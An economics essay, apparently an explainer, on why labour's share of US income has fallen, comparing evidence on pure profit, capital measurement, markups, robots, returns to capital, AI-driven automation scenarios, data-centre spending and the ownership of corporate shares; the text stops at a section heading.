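The formula's results depend on the unit used to measure capital, which they should not, and the proof does not have this problem. In the formula's simplest version, with an elasticity of 1, output per hour is proportional to *k* raised to the power (1 − *λ*), where *k* is capital per hour worked and *λ* is the labour share. If there is $100 of capital per hour, lowering *λ* from 0.60 to 0.59 multiplies output by 100 to the power 0.01, which is about 1.047, and the wage rises by 3%. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, *k*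 is 0.1, output falls by 2%, and the wage falls by 4%. The estimates would mean more if there were a natural unit for comparing a machine with an hour of work, and dollars per hour is not obviously one.

Pay can rise while the labour share falls whether or not those estimates are right, as the earlier example based on Caselli and Manning showed. But Autor and Kausik warn that a lower share will increase inequality as long as a minority owns most of the capital. Their result covers only falls caused by technology or investment in competitive markets. If the share falls because owners extract rents or use market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall directly, with no gain in output to compensate.

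## Did the income that workers lost become a return on machines or a profit above it?

Wages appear in a firm's accounts, but the ordinary return on its capital does not, because most firms own their buildings and machines and pay no rent on them. Economists have to estimate that return, and any error in the estimate changes measured pure profit by the same amount.

Suppose a firm produces $100 of value in a year, pays $60 in wages and has capital worth $300. If the capital must earn 10% a year, including enough to cover wear, the ordinary return is $30 and the remaining $10 is pure profit.

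| Required rate, including wear | Wages | Ordinary return | Pure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $60 | $24 | $16 |
| 10% | $60 | $30 | $10 |
| 12% | $60 | $36 | $4 |

Two economists can therefore agree on every figure in the accounts and still disagree about whether the owners earn a large rent.

Accounting profit does not separate the return on machines from pure profit either, because it includes the return that shareholders require. If the firm has no debt and its capital loses $15 of value a year, its accounting profit before tax is $25. At a required rate of 10%, $15 of that is an ordinary return and $10 is pure profit. The news reports of near-record profits that Jayakumar collected on an economics blog in 2026 do not make this distinction.

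### A fall in both shares

Barkai estimated the split between returns on capital and profit for US corporations outside finance between 1984 and 2014. As interest rates fell greatly, the estimated yearly cost of raising money from lenders and shareholders dropped from 11.3% to 6.3%. Adjusted for wear, tax and expected price changes, the required rate on capital dropped from 18.9% to 13.3%.

Firms normally use more capital when it becomes cheaper, but these firms did not use much more. Barkai's figures imply that they had about $1.70 of capital for each dollar of value added in 1984 and $1.90 in 2014. The ordinary return therefore fell from 32% of value added to 25%. Labour's share also fell, by about 6.5 percentage points, while pure profit rose from −5.6% to 7.9%. The increase in pure profit was worth $1.2 trillion in 2014, or about $14,600 per employee.

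On these estimates, none of the income that workers lost became an ordinary return on machines. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of automation, in which firms pay less to workers and more for equipment. If markups stay the same, any technology that lowers labour's share must raise capital's share by the same amount, according to ProMarket (2016), a University of Chicago website about competition.

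But technology can also raise the markup. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business gives Barkai's example of a dry cleaner that charges $1.25 a shirt. It spends 80 cents on labour and 40 cents on machines, and keeps 5 cents. Later it spends only 70 cents on labour and 30 cents on machines, but it still charges $1.25 because no competitor has matched its savings, so it keeps 25 cents. The shares going to labour and capital both fall, and the share going to pure profit rises, because the firm has a better method than its rivals.

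Barkai also found that labour's share fell most in the industries where the largest firms gained the most market share. This relationship is strong enough to account for most of the fall, and it does not depend on any estimate of the required return. However, large firms may have grown because they faced less competition or because, like the dry cleaner, they had lower costs.

### Profit, missing capital or the wrong rate

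In *Accounting for Factorless Income*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018) use the neutral term "factorless income" for the income left after subtracting wages and the estimated return on capital. They ask whether it is pure profit, a return on capital that statisticians have missed, or the result of using the wrong required rate of return.

If the leftover income is all profit, then profits averaged just under 20% of US business value added between 1960 and 1980, fell to almost nothing in the early 1980s and recovered to about 15% by the 2000s. That would be a strange history, with profits higher in the 1960s and 1970s than they are now. Their correlation with real interest rates would also be −0.91, meaning that profits tended to fall when rates rose. Anyone who attributes these profits to monopoly power has to explain why that power would follow interest rates so closely. When Karabarbounis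 and Neiman instead assumed a constant real interest rate of 5%, the profit share rose by only a few points after the early 1980s.

Barkai's result depends on interest rates in a similar way. If the required rate had stayed at 18.9%, the capital that firms had in 2014 would have cost about 36% of value added instead of 25%. Pure profit's share would have risen by about 3 percentage points instead of 13.5.

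Missing capital includes brands, staff training and a firm's ways of organising work. Accountants usually treat spending on these as running costs. If the firm in the first example has another $50 of such capital, its ordinary return at 10% rises by $5 and its pure profit drops from $10 to $5. This assumes the firm is not adding to its missing capital, since new investment would also raise its measured output. Karabarbounis and Neiman find that missing capital could plausibly explain the whole remainder in recent decades. But to do so for the 1960s, it would have to make up more than half of all capital, which they doubt.

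Barkai tried many assumptions about how much capital the official figures missed over time, and none accounted for the whole increase in pure profit. Some accounted for most of it, but only if the missing capital in 2014 was worth much more than all the buildings, equipment and intellectual property in those figures.

Karabarbounis and Neiman consider the most promising explanation to be that the assumed rate of return is wrong. They calculate that if pure profit had stayed at 6% of business value added, the return investors required would have moved only between about 5% and 10% over half a century. It would have risen between the 1980s and the 2000s, while interest on government bonds fell. Investors may have wanted more compensation for risk, in which case the extra income owners received was an ordinary return, not a rent.

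Karabarbounis and Neiman admit they cannot explain why the gap between this rate and bond rates changed as it did, and they describe the evidence for a rising reward for risk as mixed. Barkai assumes shareholders always require a return five percentage points above the interest rate on ten-year government bonds, and cites several studies in which the reward for risk stayed the same or fell. If the reward fell, pure profit rose more than Barkai estimates.

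The level of pure profit is less certain than its rise. Barkai's 2016 draft put it at 2.2% of value added in 1984 and 15.7% in 2014, about eight points above the published paper's figure in each year. The increase is 13.5 points in both versions, but both assume that the required return fell along with interest rates.

### When software became capital

*Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) traces the fall in the US labour share to a change in accounting. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, began to treat software as investment in 1999. It did the same in 2013 for research and for original works such as films and books. It applied both changes to earlier years too.

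Suppose a firm buys $5 of software. The old rule subtracted the $5 as a running cost, leaving $100 of value added and a labour share of 60%. The new rule keeps the $5 in value added, and the agency assigns all of it to capital. Value added rises to $105 and the labour share falls to 57%, although nobody's pay has changed.

This matters more now than it used to, because such spending grew from about 1% of business value added in 1947 to 5% in 2017. The business figures that Koh and colleagues report give these shares for employees:

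| How the accounts treat intellectual property | Employees' share, 1947 | Employees' share, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| As a running cost | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| As investment | 51.1% | 49.8% |

For the whole economy, and using a broader definition of income, they find that labour's share fell from 54.2% to about 51% under the new rule but had no trend under the old one. Since the 1980s, software alone has driven the difference.

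Koh and colleagues question the assumption that workers receive none of the income from software, though they do not object to calling it capital. Founders and engineers often accept shares in place of some pay, and at an early stage of funding they still own 52% of the average start-up. The national accounts also leave out gains on some employee stock options. Part of what looks like capital income may therefore be pay for writing the software.

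Barkai (2021), in *The Decline of the Labor Share is not Explained by the Capitalization*, rejects the main finding of Koh and colleagues. He objects that they fit a single trend line to data from 1929 onwards, which blends decades of stability with a fall that began in the 1980s. Using the same data, Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2025), in *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline*, find a clear fall in recent decades whether or not spending on software and research counts as investment. They add that software and research lose value so quickly that depreciation cancels nearly all of the extra investment, and the choice of rule therefore hardly affects labour's share after depreciation.

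Koh and colleagues' own figures support the point about depreciation, which had reached 88% of investment in intellectual property by 2017. But the long trend line cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Koh and colleagues also looked at corporations from 1975 to 2010 alone and found no significant trend under the old rule.

The starting year matters for the wider argument too. CEPR's *Actually, the Labor Share Has Not Been Declining* (2024) finds that workers' share of corporate income after depreciation was almost the same in 1947 (67.7%) and 2023 (67.8%). Comparing only those two years can hide a rise followed by a fall, just as starting in the early 1980s hides the high profits of the 1960s.

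### Have markups risen?

Another way to look for rents is to measure markups. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated them for publicly listed US companies from 1955 to 2016. Calculating a markup requires the cost of making one more unit, which companies do not publish, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred it from spending on inputs that firms can easily vary, such as materials.

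Suppose that a firm spends 70% of its revenue on these inputs, and that 1% more of them yields 0.85% more output. The extra output is worth 0.85% of revenue and costs 0.70% of revenue, so the firm's markup, the ratio of its price to the cost of one more unit, is 0.85 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.21. If the firm later spends 53% of its revenue on these inputs, and 1% more of them still yields 0.85% more output, its markup is about 1.60.

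By this method, the average price rose from 21% above cost in 1980 to 61% above it in 2016. The average rose because the firms with the highest markups raised them further and high-markup firms gained market share. The typical firm's markup did not change.

A high markup may only cover overheads, in which case it is not a rent. A software company, for example, spends heavily before its first sale, but each extra copy costs almost nothing. De Loecker and colleagues found that overheads grew from 15% to 21% of total costs, but profit after all costs still rose from about 1% of sales to 8%. That calculation includes the cost of capital, so the problem of the required return applies here too.

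Karabarbounis and Neiman showed that an earlier version of the markup estimate depended on which costs count as variable. Companies now report more of their costs as selling and administration and fewer as the cost of goods sold. When Karabarbounis and Neiman counted both, sales were 1.20 times costs in 1953, 1.14 times in 1980 and 1.22 times in 2014. But some selling and administrative costs are fixed, so this measure may understate markups.

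A more basic criticism, from Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), is that the striking rise in markups reported in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* depends on unreported data restrictions that removed 27% of the available observations. In the full sample, markups rose less until late in the period, and finance and insurance companies accounted for almost all of the increase. De Loecker and colleagues have published a response, and Benkard and colleagues have prepared a rejoinder.

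If Benkard and colleagues are right, the markup estimates give little support to Barkai, whose figures exclude finance. The competition scholars Jonathan Baker and Fiona Scott Morton still think market power has grown, because several studies with different methods and weaknesses suggest it has. They accept that some of the evidence may have harmless explanations.

### Do robots raise markups?

If robots raise markups, technology and market power are partly overlapping explanations for the fall in labour's share. *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms*, by Joel Stiebale, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner, found that robots in European manufacturing raised productivity most at firms that were already the most productive. Those firms increased their markups and profits, while less profitable firms tended to fall behind. Sales shifted towards the high-markup firms, which lowered labour's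 share. Like the dry cleaner, the leading firms gained a cost advantage that competitors could not match.

In *Automation, Human Task Innovation, and Labor Share*, a study of nine European countries, Jeong identifies rising markups as the main cause of the fall in labour's share. But Jeong's model treats markups and automation as separate causes, so if a robot gives a firm the power to raise its markup, the resulting fall in labour's share is attributed to the markup and not to the robot. Jeong also describes the negative effect of robots as significant in the abstract but insignificant in the introduction.

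Studies that divide the US decline among several causes also disagree. *The Decline of the Labor Share* (2022) compares markups, workers' bargaining power, cheaper equipment and automation. It identifies automation as the main cause, with markups important in the last 20 years. Bazot and Guerreiro (2025), in *A decomposition of the labor share decline in the US business sector*, give the largest roles to machines taking over tasks and to a shift of rents from workers to owners. Rents can shift this way without prices rising, for instance if a union loses the power to claim part of a firm's profit.

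Herrendorf and Bridgman find in *Labor Share, Markups, and Input-Output Linkages* that markups were the main cause of the fall in workers' share of income, and that supply chains magnified their effect. Suppose a gear maker pays $100 in wages and sells the gears for $120. A robot maker buys the gears, pays $80 in wages, and sells the robot for $240. Each firm has a markup of 20%, and workers receive $180 in total, or 75% of the final price. If one firm did all the work with the same markup, it would charge $216 and workers would receive 83%.

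Higher markups can also raise labor's share of income. The Cleveland Fed's *Do Higher Markups Lower Labor's Share of Income* (2024) argues that they make equipment more expensive, which helps firms that rely more on workers gain market share. A patent that doubles the price of a robot may enrich the patent's owner and still save some jobs, because fewer firms will buy the robot.

### Can these figures identify patents?

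None of these studies shows how much of the profit comes from patents. De Loecker and colleagues call themselves "agnostic" about why market power rose, and mention new technology and weaker enforcement of competition law as possible causes. Jeong uses US patents only to measure the progress of automation.

Some results suggest that patents are at most part of the explanation. In the 2016 draft, Barkai found that the link between concentration and labour's falling share remained after he excluded industries that do a lot of research, where patents should matter most. If most of the rise in markups occurred in finance and insurance, that is also evidence against a large role for patents, which matter much less there than in drugs or machinery.

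The national accounts cannot separate patent income from other rents because they value most research at what it cost, not at what it earns. The owner of the gripper patent in the earlier example collects $40 million a year from research that cost $30 million. The accounts also count three similar projects that failed as investment, which brings the total to $120 million. If research must earn 25% a year to cover its loss of value and provide a normal return, $30 million of the income is the ordinary return and the other $10 million appears as pure profit. The same $10 million would appear if the owner relied on a secret manufacturing method, or on customers who could not easily switch, instead of a patent.

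To measure how much profit comes from patents, researchers have to follow firms as they win or lose patents. Kline and colleagues did this, but only for small American firms. Most of the pure profit that Barkai measures probably belongs to much larger companies.

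## Does automation raise the return on owning capital?

The return on capital is the yearly income from each dollar invested. Capital's share of income also depends on how much people have invested, so it can rise while the return stays the same or falls.

Suppose businesses use $3 of capital for each $1 of yearly output, and each dollar of capital costs 11.5 cents a year to use. Five cents cover wear and 6.5 cents go to the owner. Capital's share of output is then 3 × 11.5%, or 34.5%. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, use these figures for the United States in 1980. By 2014 the share was about 43%, which could have happened in two ways:

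| | Capital per $1 of output | Yearly cost of using it | Owner's return | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $3.00 | 11.5% | 6.5% | 34.5% |
| More capital, same return | $3.74 | 11.5% | 6.5% | 43% |
| Some more capital, higher return | $3.44 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 43% |

If the return on capital stays at 6.5%, someone with $1,000 of capital still earns $65 a year, and owners as a group receive more only because they have saved more. If the return rises to 7.5%, the same $1,000 earns $75, and people who were already rich gain without saving more.

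### Why savers might want a higher return

Caselli and Manning's optimistic result for wages assumes that investors will finance any number of machines at an unchanged return. Moll and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, every fortune starts with saved wages, and each year 4.5% of households lose or spend everything they own. An owner may die without leaving an inheritance, an heir may spend one, or a business may fail. Other households then have to rebuild that capital from their own income. When automation makes capital more important and wages less important, they have to build up wealth faster, which they do only if saving earns a higher return.

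In the simplest version, the return is

r = ρ + p × σ × α

Here ρ is the return people want just for waiting, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, σ measures how reluctant people are to postpone spending, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. With p at 4.5% and σ at 2, each rise of 10 percentage points in α adds 0.9 percentage points to the return. If nobody ever lost a fortune (p = 0), the return would always go back to ρ and the whole gain from automation would go to wages.

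A small rise in the return on capital can cancel workers' gains from automation. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $34.50 pays for capital and $65.50 pays wages. Automation then saves $2.50. If the cost of using capital rises by a tenth, owners receive $3.45 more for the capital they already have. That is 95 cents more than automation saved, so average wages fall by about 1.5%.

Moll and colleagues included enough automation in the model to account for the whole rise in capital's share of income between 1980 and 2014, assuming that a machine does an automated task 30% more cheaply than a person. In the model, the return on capital rose permanently from 6.5% to 7.2% and output grew by 11%, but average wages were 3% lower in 2020 and 1% lower in the long run. The return rose even though the model's savers respond strongly to it, with an extra percentage point eventually increasing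 capital by about 50%. Moll and colleagues think the evidence suggests that savers respond less than this, in which case the return would rise further.

In this version, no one has a patent or a monopoly. The return rises to 7.2% because people would not finance the last few machines for less, so on those machines it is an ordinary return. Savers who would have accepted 6.5% also receive 7.2%, and the difference is a rent by the usual definition, even though they did nothing to seek it.

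### How a higher return concentrates wealth

In 1980 the top 1% of Americans by income received about 8% of all labour income and 15% of all capital income. Moving one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would therefore have raised their share of national income by only 0.07 percentage points. Their share rose from 10% to 20% by 2012, so the shift from labour to capital cannot explain much of the increase unless ownership also became more concentrated.

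A higher return can concentrate ownership because wealth compounds. In a fuller version of the model, only 6.6% of households can own businesses, and the rest can hold only safe bonds. Moll and colleagues define the return gap as the investors' return minus the return at which their wealth would grow only as fast as the economy. Automation raises this gap from 4 to 5.2 percentage points. The wealth of the average investor who avoids disaster then grows faster than the economy by about 2.6% a year instead of 2%. Over 40 years, that investor's wealth relative to the economy grows by a factor of 2.8 instead of 2.2.

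The income share of the top 0.1% would rise from about 4% to about 9%, by the standard formula for this kind of distribution. The actual share peaked at 12% in 2007. The effects elsewhere depend heavily on whether the return can rise:

| Position in the income distribution | Change in income when the return can rise | Change in income when the return is fixed in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 5% to 10% lower | 10% to 18% higher |
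| 50th to 80th percentile | Little change | 10% to 18% higher |
| Lower half of the top 1% | About 20% higher | 10% to 18% higher |
| Top 0.1% | About 55% higher | 10% to 18% higher |

These results show what automation would do if it had caused the entire fall in labour's share, which Moll and colleagues do not claim. They also note that higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on wealth at the top, so we cannot tell from a rising return alone whether robots or monopolies are responsible. The model also does not match how fast top incomes rose.

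### What investors have actually earned

Moll and colleagues compare three measures of the return on US business capital, all of which rose by one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020. Each measure divides income after wages, wear and tax by the cost of replacing the capital, then adds expected gains in the capital's price. Safe interest rates seem to contradict the model, because the long-run US rate fell by about three percentage points after inflation between 1960 and 2020. But robots and factories are risky investments, so the safe rate doesn't measure what their owners earn.

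Falling interest rates can help business owners, because many of them borrow. An investor who puts $100 of savings and $30 of borrowed money into a business that returns 7% earns $7.90 when the interest rate is 4% and $8.80 when it is 1%. Rich American households borrow on roughly this scale, counting the debts of the companies they own. Allowing for this, Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since the 1980s. The return gap has widened by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, but a good part of that comes from slower economic growth.

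These measures combine the ordinary return on machines with patent royalties, monopoly profit and the income from any capital missing from the accounts. The widening gap between business returns and safe rates is therefore largely the same unexplained income that Barkai interpreted as pure profit and that Karabarbounis and Neiman thought might be a reward for risk.

Share prices are also a poor guide because a shift of income from workers to owners can raise them without raising the return for later buyers. Suppose a share costs $100 and pays $5 a year. The company then gives workers a smaller share of its income and pays shareholders $6. If investors still want a 5% return, the price rises to $120. The current owner makes a one-time gain of 20%, and the next buyer earns 5% as before. Such gains continue only if income keeps shifting to owners. Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson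 found in a 2019 study that these gains were large. They estimated that lasting shifts of income between workers and owners account for 2.1 percentage points of the post-war rise in US stock market returns, according to Moll and colleagues.

### More machines, lower returns

The elasticity of substitution, the measure of how easily machines can replace workers, also determines how far the return falls when people accumulate capital.

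Suppose an economy produces $300 a year with a fixed number of workers and $1,000 of capital. Before subtracting wear, capital earns $100, which is one third of output and 10% of its value. Capital then doubles to $2,000 while technology stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output | Wages | Capital's income | Capital's share | Income per $100 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | $300 | $200 | $100 | 33% | $10.00 |
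| 0.5 | $360 | $288 | $72 | 20% | $3.60 |
| 1 | $378 | $252 | $126 | 33% | $6.30 |
| 2 | $389 | $228 | $161 | 41% | $8.05 |

In the table, doubling capital multiplies the ratio of capital's income to wages by 2 to the power (1 − 1/elasticity). The ratio starts at 1 to 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, it halves to 1 to 4, so capital receives a fifth of output. At an elasticity of 2, it rises by 41%, to about 1 to 1.41.

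With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.5, doubling the capital stock lowers owners' total income from it, because there are not enough workers to use the extra machines well. With an elasticity of 2, owners' share of income grows. In all three cases, though, each $100 of capital earns less and wages rise. Adding more machines of the same kind does not raise the return on them. The return rises only if new technology improves machines faster than people build more of them.

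### If machines could do almost everything

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel set off a debate about the extreme case in December 2025 with *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A hammer is worth less when there aren't enough hands to use it, so accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages, which counteracted the concentration of wealth.

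Several kinds of evidence suggest that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also work mostly on saving labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the bottleneck.

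Trammell and Patel argue that the correction stops once robots and AI can do all work. Robots can build and run more robots, so a new robot stays useful however many there already are. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%, and income becomes at least as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient for US incomes before redistribution is 0.42, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). They think it could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

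The rich tend to earn higher returns because they can afford better advice and can buy into young private companies that are closed to small investors. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel expect this to continue, because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. They accept that AI might make such companies easier to value, or small savings easier to pool. But if the gap persists, the richest investors' share of all wealth will keep growing, and Trammell and Patel see a global tax on capital as almost the only remedy.

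The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. He describes two ways it could reach 100%. Machines might become perfect substitutes for people in every task. Otherwise, capital must grow without limit, which happens only if the return on one more machine stays above what savers require, however many machines there are.

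The example shows how hard this second condition is to meet. At an elasticity of 2, the income from $100 of capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below $3.33. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want another 4%, $100 of capital has to earn $9. People therefore stop adding capital when there is about 38% more of it than at the start, and capital's share stops at 37%. If technology made the whole economy three times as productive, the minimum would rise to $10. That is above $9, so accumulation would never stop and capital's share would approach 100%. Wages would also keep rising, because each worker would have more and more capital to work with, but they would become a negligible part of total income.

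Albrecht adds that rapid progress raises the return an investment must earn. Next year's chips make this year's less valuable, and an investor has to recover that loss. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, it must earn 33% a year indefinitely. Capital's share might then settle at 70% or 80%. The progress that makes old chips obsolete also lets the same savings buy more computing power next year, which weakens this argument. But it still shows that very productive machines can be a poor investment.

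Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, set out conditions that are together enough to drive labour's share of income to zero. The first is that people can own ever more machines, while each person's skills are tied to one body. Automation must be technically possible in every sector, and robots must be productive enough at making more robots. Demand must not shift towards goods that need human work as people get richer, and savers must be patient enough. The condition on demand may be the easiest to doubt, because people might pay more and more for human teachers, carers or musicians even if machines could do the same work.

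Other critics accept the economic argument but doubt that people would keep owning the capital. In *Dos Capital*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's stated assumptions, but finds two unstated ones implausible. These are that people would remain the main owners of capital even though AI systems could manage it better, and that governments would respect property claims of unlimited size. If AI systems could own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with nearly all of it. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI could become so capable and "still be controlled by humans and governed by property laws" of today. Thompson also expects that ideas about property would change as goods became abundant.

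Baker made a related point about patents, that the value of owning a robot depends on the law. The return on capital goes to its legal owner, and an elasticity can't be used to predict who that will be after such a large change. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when full automation will arrive. Their argument is conditional, and so far neither the elasticity estimates nor the measured capital share shows that the condition has been met.

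### Simulations that add a rent from AI

In two simulations from 2026, owners have a second source of income besides the return on machines. Both simulations calculate their results from assumptions, and neither measures what owners actually receive.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 households over 600 periods. In the model, robots do routine work, and since anyone can build more of them, competition pushes down their return. AI does office work, and the company that owns the AI model charges more than the cost of running it. Wossnig sets this charge at a quarter of the value that AI and office workers produce together, or about 13% of the economy's output.

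If the owner is foreign and pays no tax on the charge, it uses the money to buy local companies and ends up with about 70% of the country's capital. If the owners live in the country, the capital stays locally owned but wealth becomes more unequal. The Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.60 instead of 0.54, and the richest tenth own 47% instead of 44%. The share of the top 1% hardly changes because the simulation distributes the rent in proportion to the shares people already own. In reality, a few founders might hold much of it.

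The 70% figure could be too high, because the foreign owner in that version can spend its income only on local assets. When Wossnig lets the owner take goods home instead, it buys fewer of those assets. The figure could also be too low. If AI companies gain pricing power as automation spreads, the rent could grow to a quarter of output or more, and the foreign owner would end up with almost all of the country's capital. Wossnig assumes that the industry will earn this rent once it matures. The leading AI developers were still losing money when Wossnig wrote in June 2026, and competition could yet remove the rent.

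The other simulation, in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026), casts doubt on whether automation raises the return at all. It calculates the owners' return as the return on productive capital plus their share of the rents from automation. The figures below compare an economy without automation to two scenarios with it.

| | No automation | Harmful scenario | Productive scenario |
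|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Income per $100 of capital | $19.80 | $19.20 | $17.50 |
| Yearly loss of value per $100 | $6.00 | $19.10 | $6.90 |
| Return on capital | 13.8% | 0.1% | 10.6% |

In the harmful scenario, automation makes existing equipment obsolete so quickly that its loss of value offsets nearly all the income it earns. Rents from automation add half a percentage point to the owners' return, bringing it to only 0.6%. In the productive scenario, output is 44% higher, but people save so much more that capital becomes abundant and its return falls. Rents do not raise the return in this scenario because automating costs more than they bring in.

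Bayraktar chose the rate of obsolescence without a direct estimate and presents the results as scenarios. In Bayraktar's model, automation makes machines lose value faster but their share of output stays at 36%, whereas in the model of Moll and colleagues, automation raises capital's share and depreciation stays constant.

### What owners can lose

Obsolescence is already a practical problem for companies that build AI data centres. Amazon expected to invest about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together, that is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

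Wossnig assumes that the simulated data centres lose 18% of their value a year, a rate that averages over chips that date quickly and buildings that last. If investors also want a 10% return, the $740 billion has to bring in about $207 billion in its first year, after electricity, staff and other running costs. If it brings in less, the owners earn below an ordinary return, however useful the AI is to its customers. Next year's spending will have to earn additional income.

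These four companies and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including some leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Alphabet and Meta have spent more cash on the build-out than their businesses bring in. If demand for AI is lower than expected, the companies will still owe rent on the buildings.

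Investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance the spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

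AI may have raised productivity despite the fall in share prices. If companies have built too many data centres, they will compete to fill them and the price of AI services will drop, so more of the gain will go to customers and less to shareholders. Share prices can also fall while profits rise, as Trammell and Patel note. If heavy demand for capital pushes up interest rates, as Krugman thinks data centres are doing, investors want a higher return from shares too. A share that pays $5 a year is worth $100 to someone who wants 5%. If the payment rises to $7 but investors want 10%, the share is worth $70.

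Shares in chip makers fell by about a quarter between the end of September and the end of November, so someone who bought in November paid less for the same claim on future profits than someone who bought in September. If those profits turn out as people expected in September, the later buyer will receive about a third more profit per dollar invested.

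## Who owns the robots, and do the owners form a class that seeks rents?

Most working robots belong to companies, so their earnings go to whoever owns those companies. The Chinese appliance maker Midea owns the German robot company KUKA, and the carmaker Hyundai bought control of the American company Boston Dynamics in 2021. Governments also own shares, and Norway's state fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which gives Norwegians a small stake in most of the listed companies that make or use robots.

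A company can have many kinds of owner. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia, held about 3.5% of it in 2025. A 3.5% share of the $65.3 billion quarterly profit Nvidia reported in November 2026 would be about $2.3 billion. The fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock together held more than 15% on behalf of millions of savers.

### From companies to households

The following breakdown of US corporate shares in late 2023 comes from Yardeni Research's *Who Owns US Equities in the US?* (2023), which uses Federal Reserve data.

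| Holder | Value | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Households and non-profit organisations, directly | $28.9 trillion | 41% |
| Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds | $18.3 trillion | 26% |
| Foreign investors | $11.9 trillion | 17% |
| Pension funds and insurers | $7.8 trillion | 11% |
| Others | $3.2 trillion | 5% |

The foreign part may have grown since. *Foreign investors are loving the U.S. stock market* (Peck, 2026) reports that foreigners' net purchases of US shares and funds reached a record $425.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that foreigners held about 58% of the value of British listed companies at the end of 2022, while British individuals held about 11%. If a British listed company keeps the saving from a robot, more than half of it will probably go to shareholders abroad.

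In the United States, the richest 1% of households held 50.9% of corporate shares and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, and the poorer half held 0.6%. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) takes these figures from the Federal Reserve's September update. In its June update, the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) put the poorer half's share at 1.1% for the first quarter. The share is tiny in both updates, and the difference is more likely due to a revision than to heavy selling.

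Ownership is also concentrated within the top 1%. That group held $28.3 trillion in stocks and mutual fund shares in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The richest tenth of the group held $13.3 trillion of that, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). This is about $100 million per household in that tenth.

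If an American company with typical shareholders keeps the whole $40 saving from a robot task, about $7 goes abroad, $4 to pension funds and insurers, and $27 to households and funds. The richest 1% receive up to $14 of that $27, and the poorer half of households about 16 cents. The calculation mixes figures from 2023 and 2026 and ignores tax. It also somewhat overstates the share of the richest 1%, because workplace pension plans own some of the funds.

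Retirement savings are spread more widely. In a defined-contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), each worker has an account whose value rises and falls with its investments. The richest 0.1% hold 1.2% of the money in these plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and the rest of the top 1% hold 10.6%. The top 1% therefore hold about 12% of this money, compared with half of directly held shares and funds.

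In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises a pension based on salary and years of service. The top 1% hold less than 7% of these promises. But a member gains little if robots make the fund's shares more valuable, because the promised pension stays the same and the employer can pay less into the fund. So a teacher whose pension fund owns Nvidia shares does not own Nvidia in the same sense as someone who holds the shares in a 401(k).

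In 2025, 56% of American families owned stock in some kind of account, down from 58% in 2022, but only 19% directly owned shares in individual companies. Beren (2026) reports these results from the Federal Reserve's three-yearly survey in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*. The median direct holding was $30,000, while the average was $524,300. If robots raised all share prices by 10%, the median direct owner would gain $3,000 and the average holding would rise by more than $52,000. Most families therefore have some stake in the profits from automation, but for most of them it is far too small to replace a wage.

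### The case for calling the owners a class

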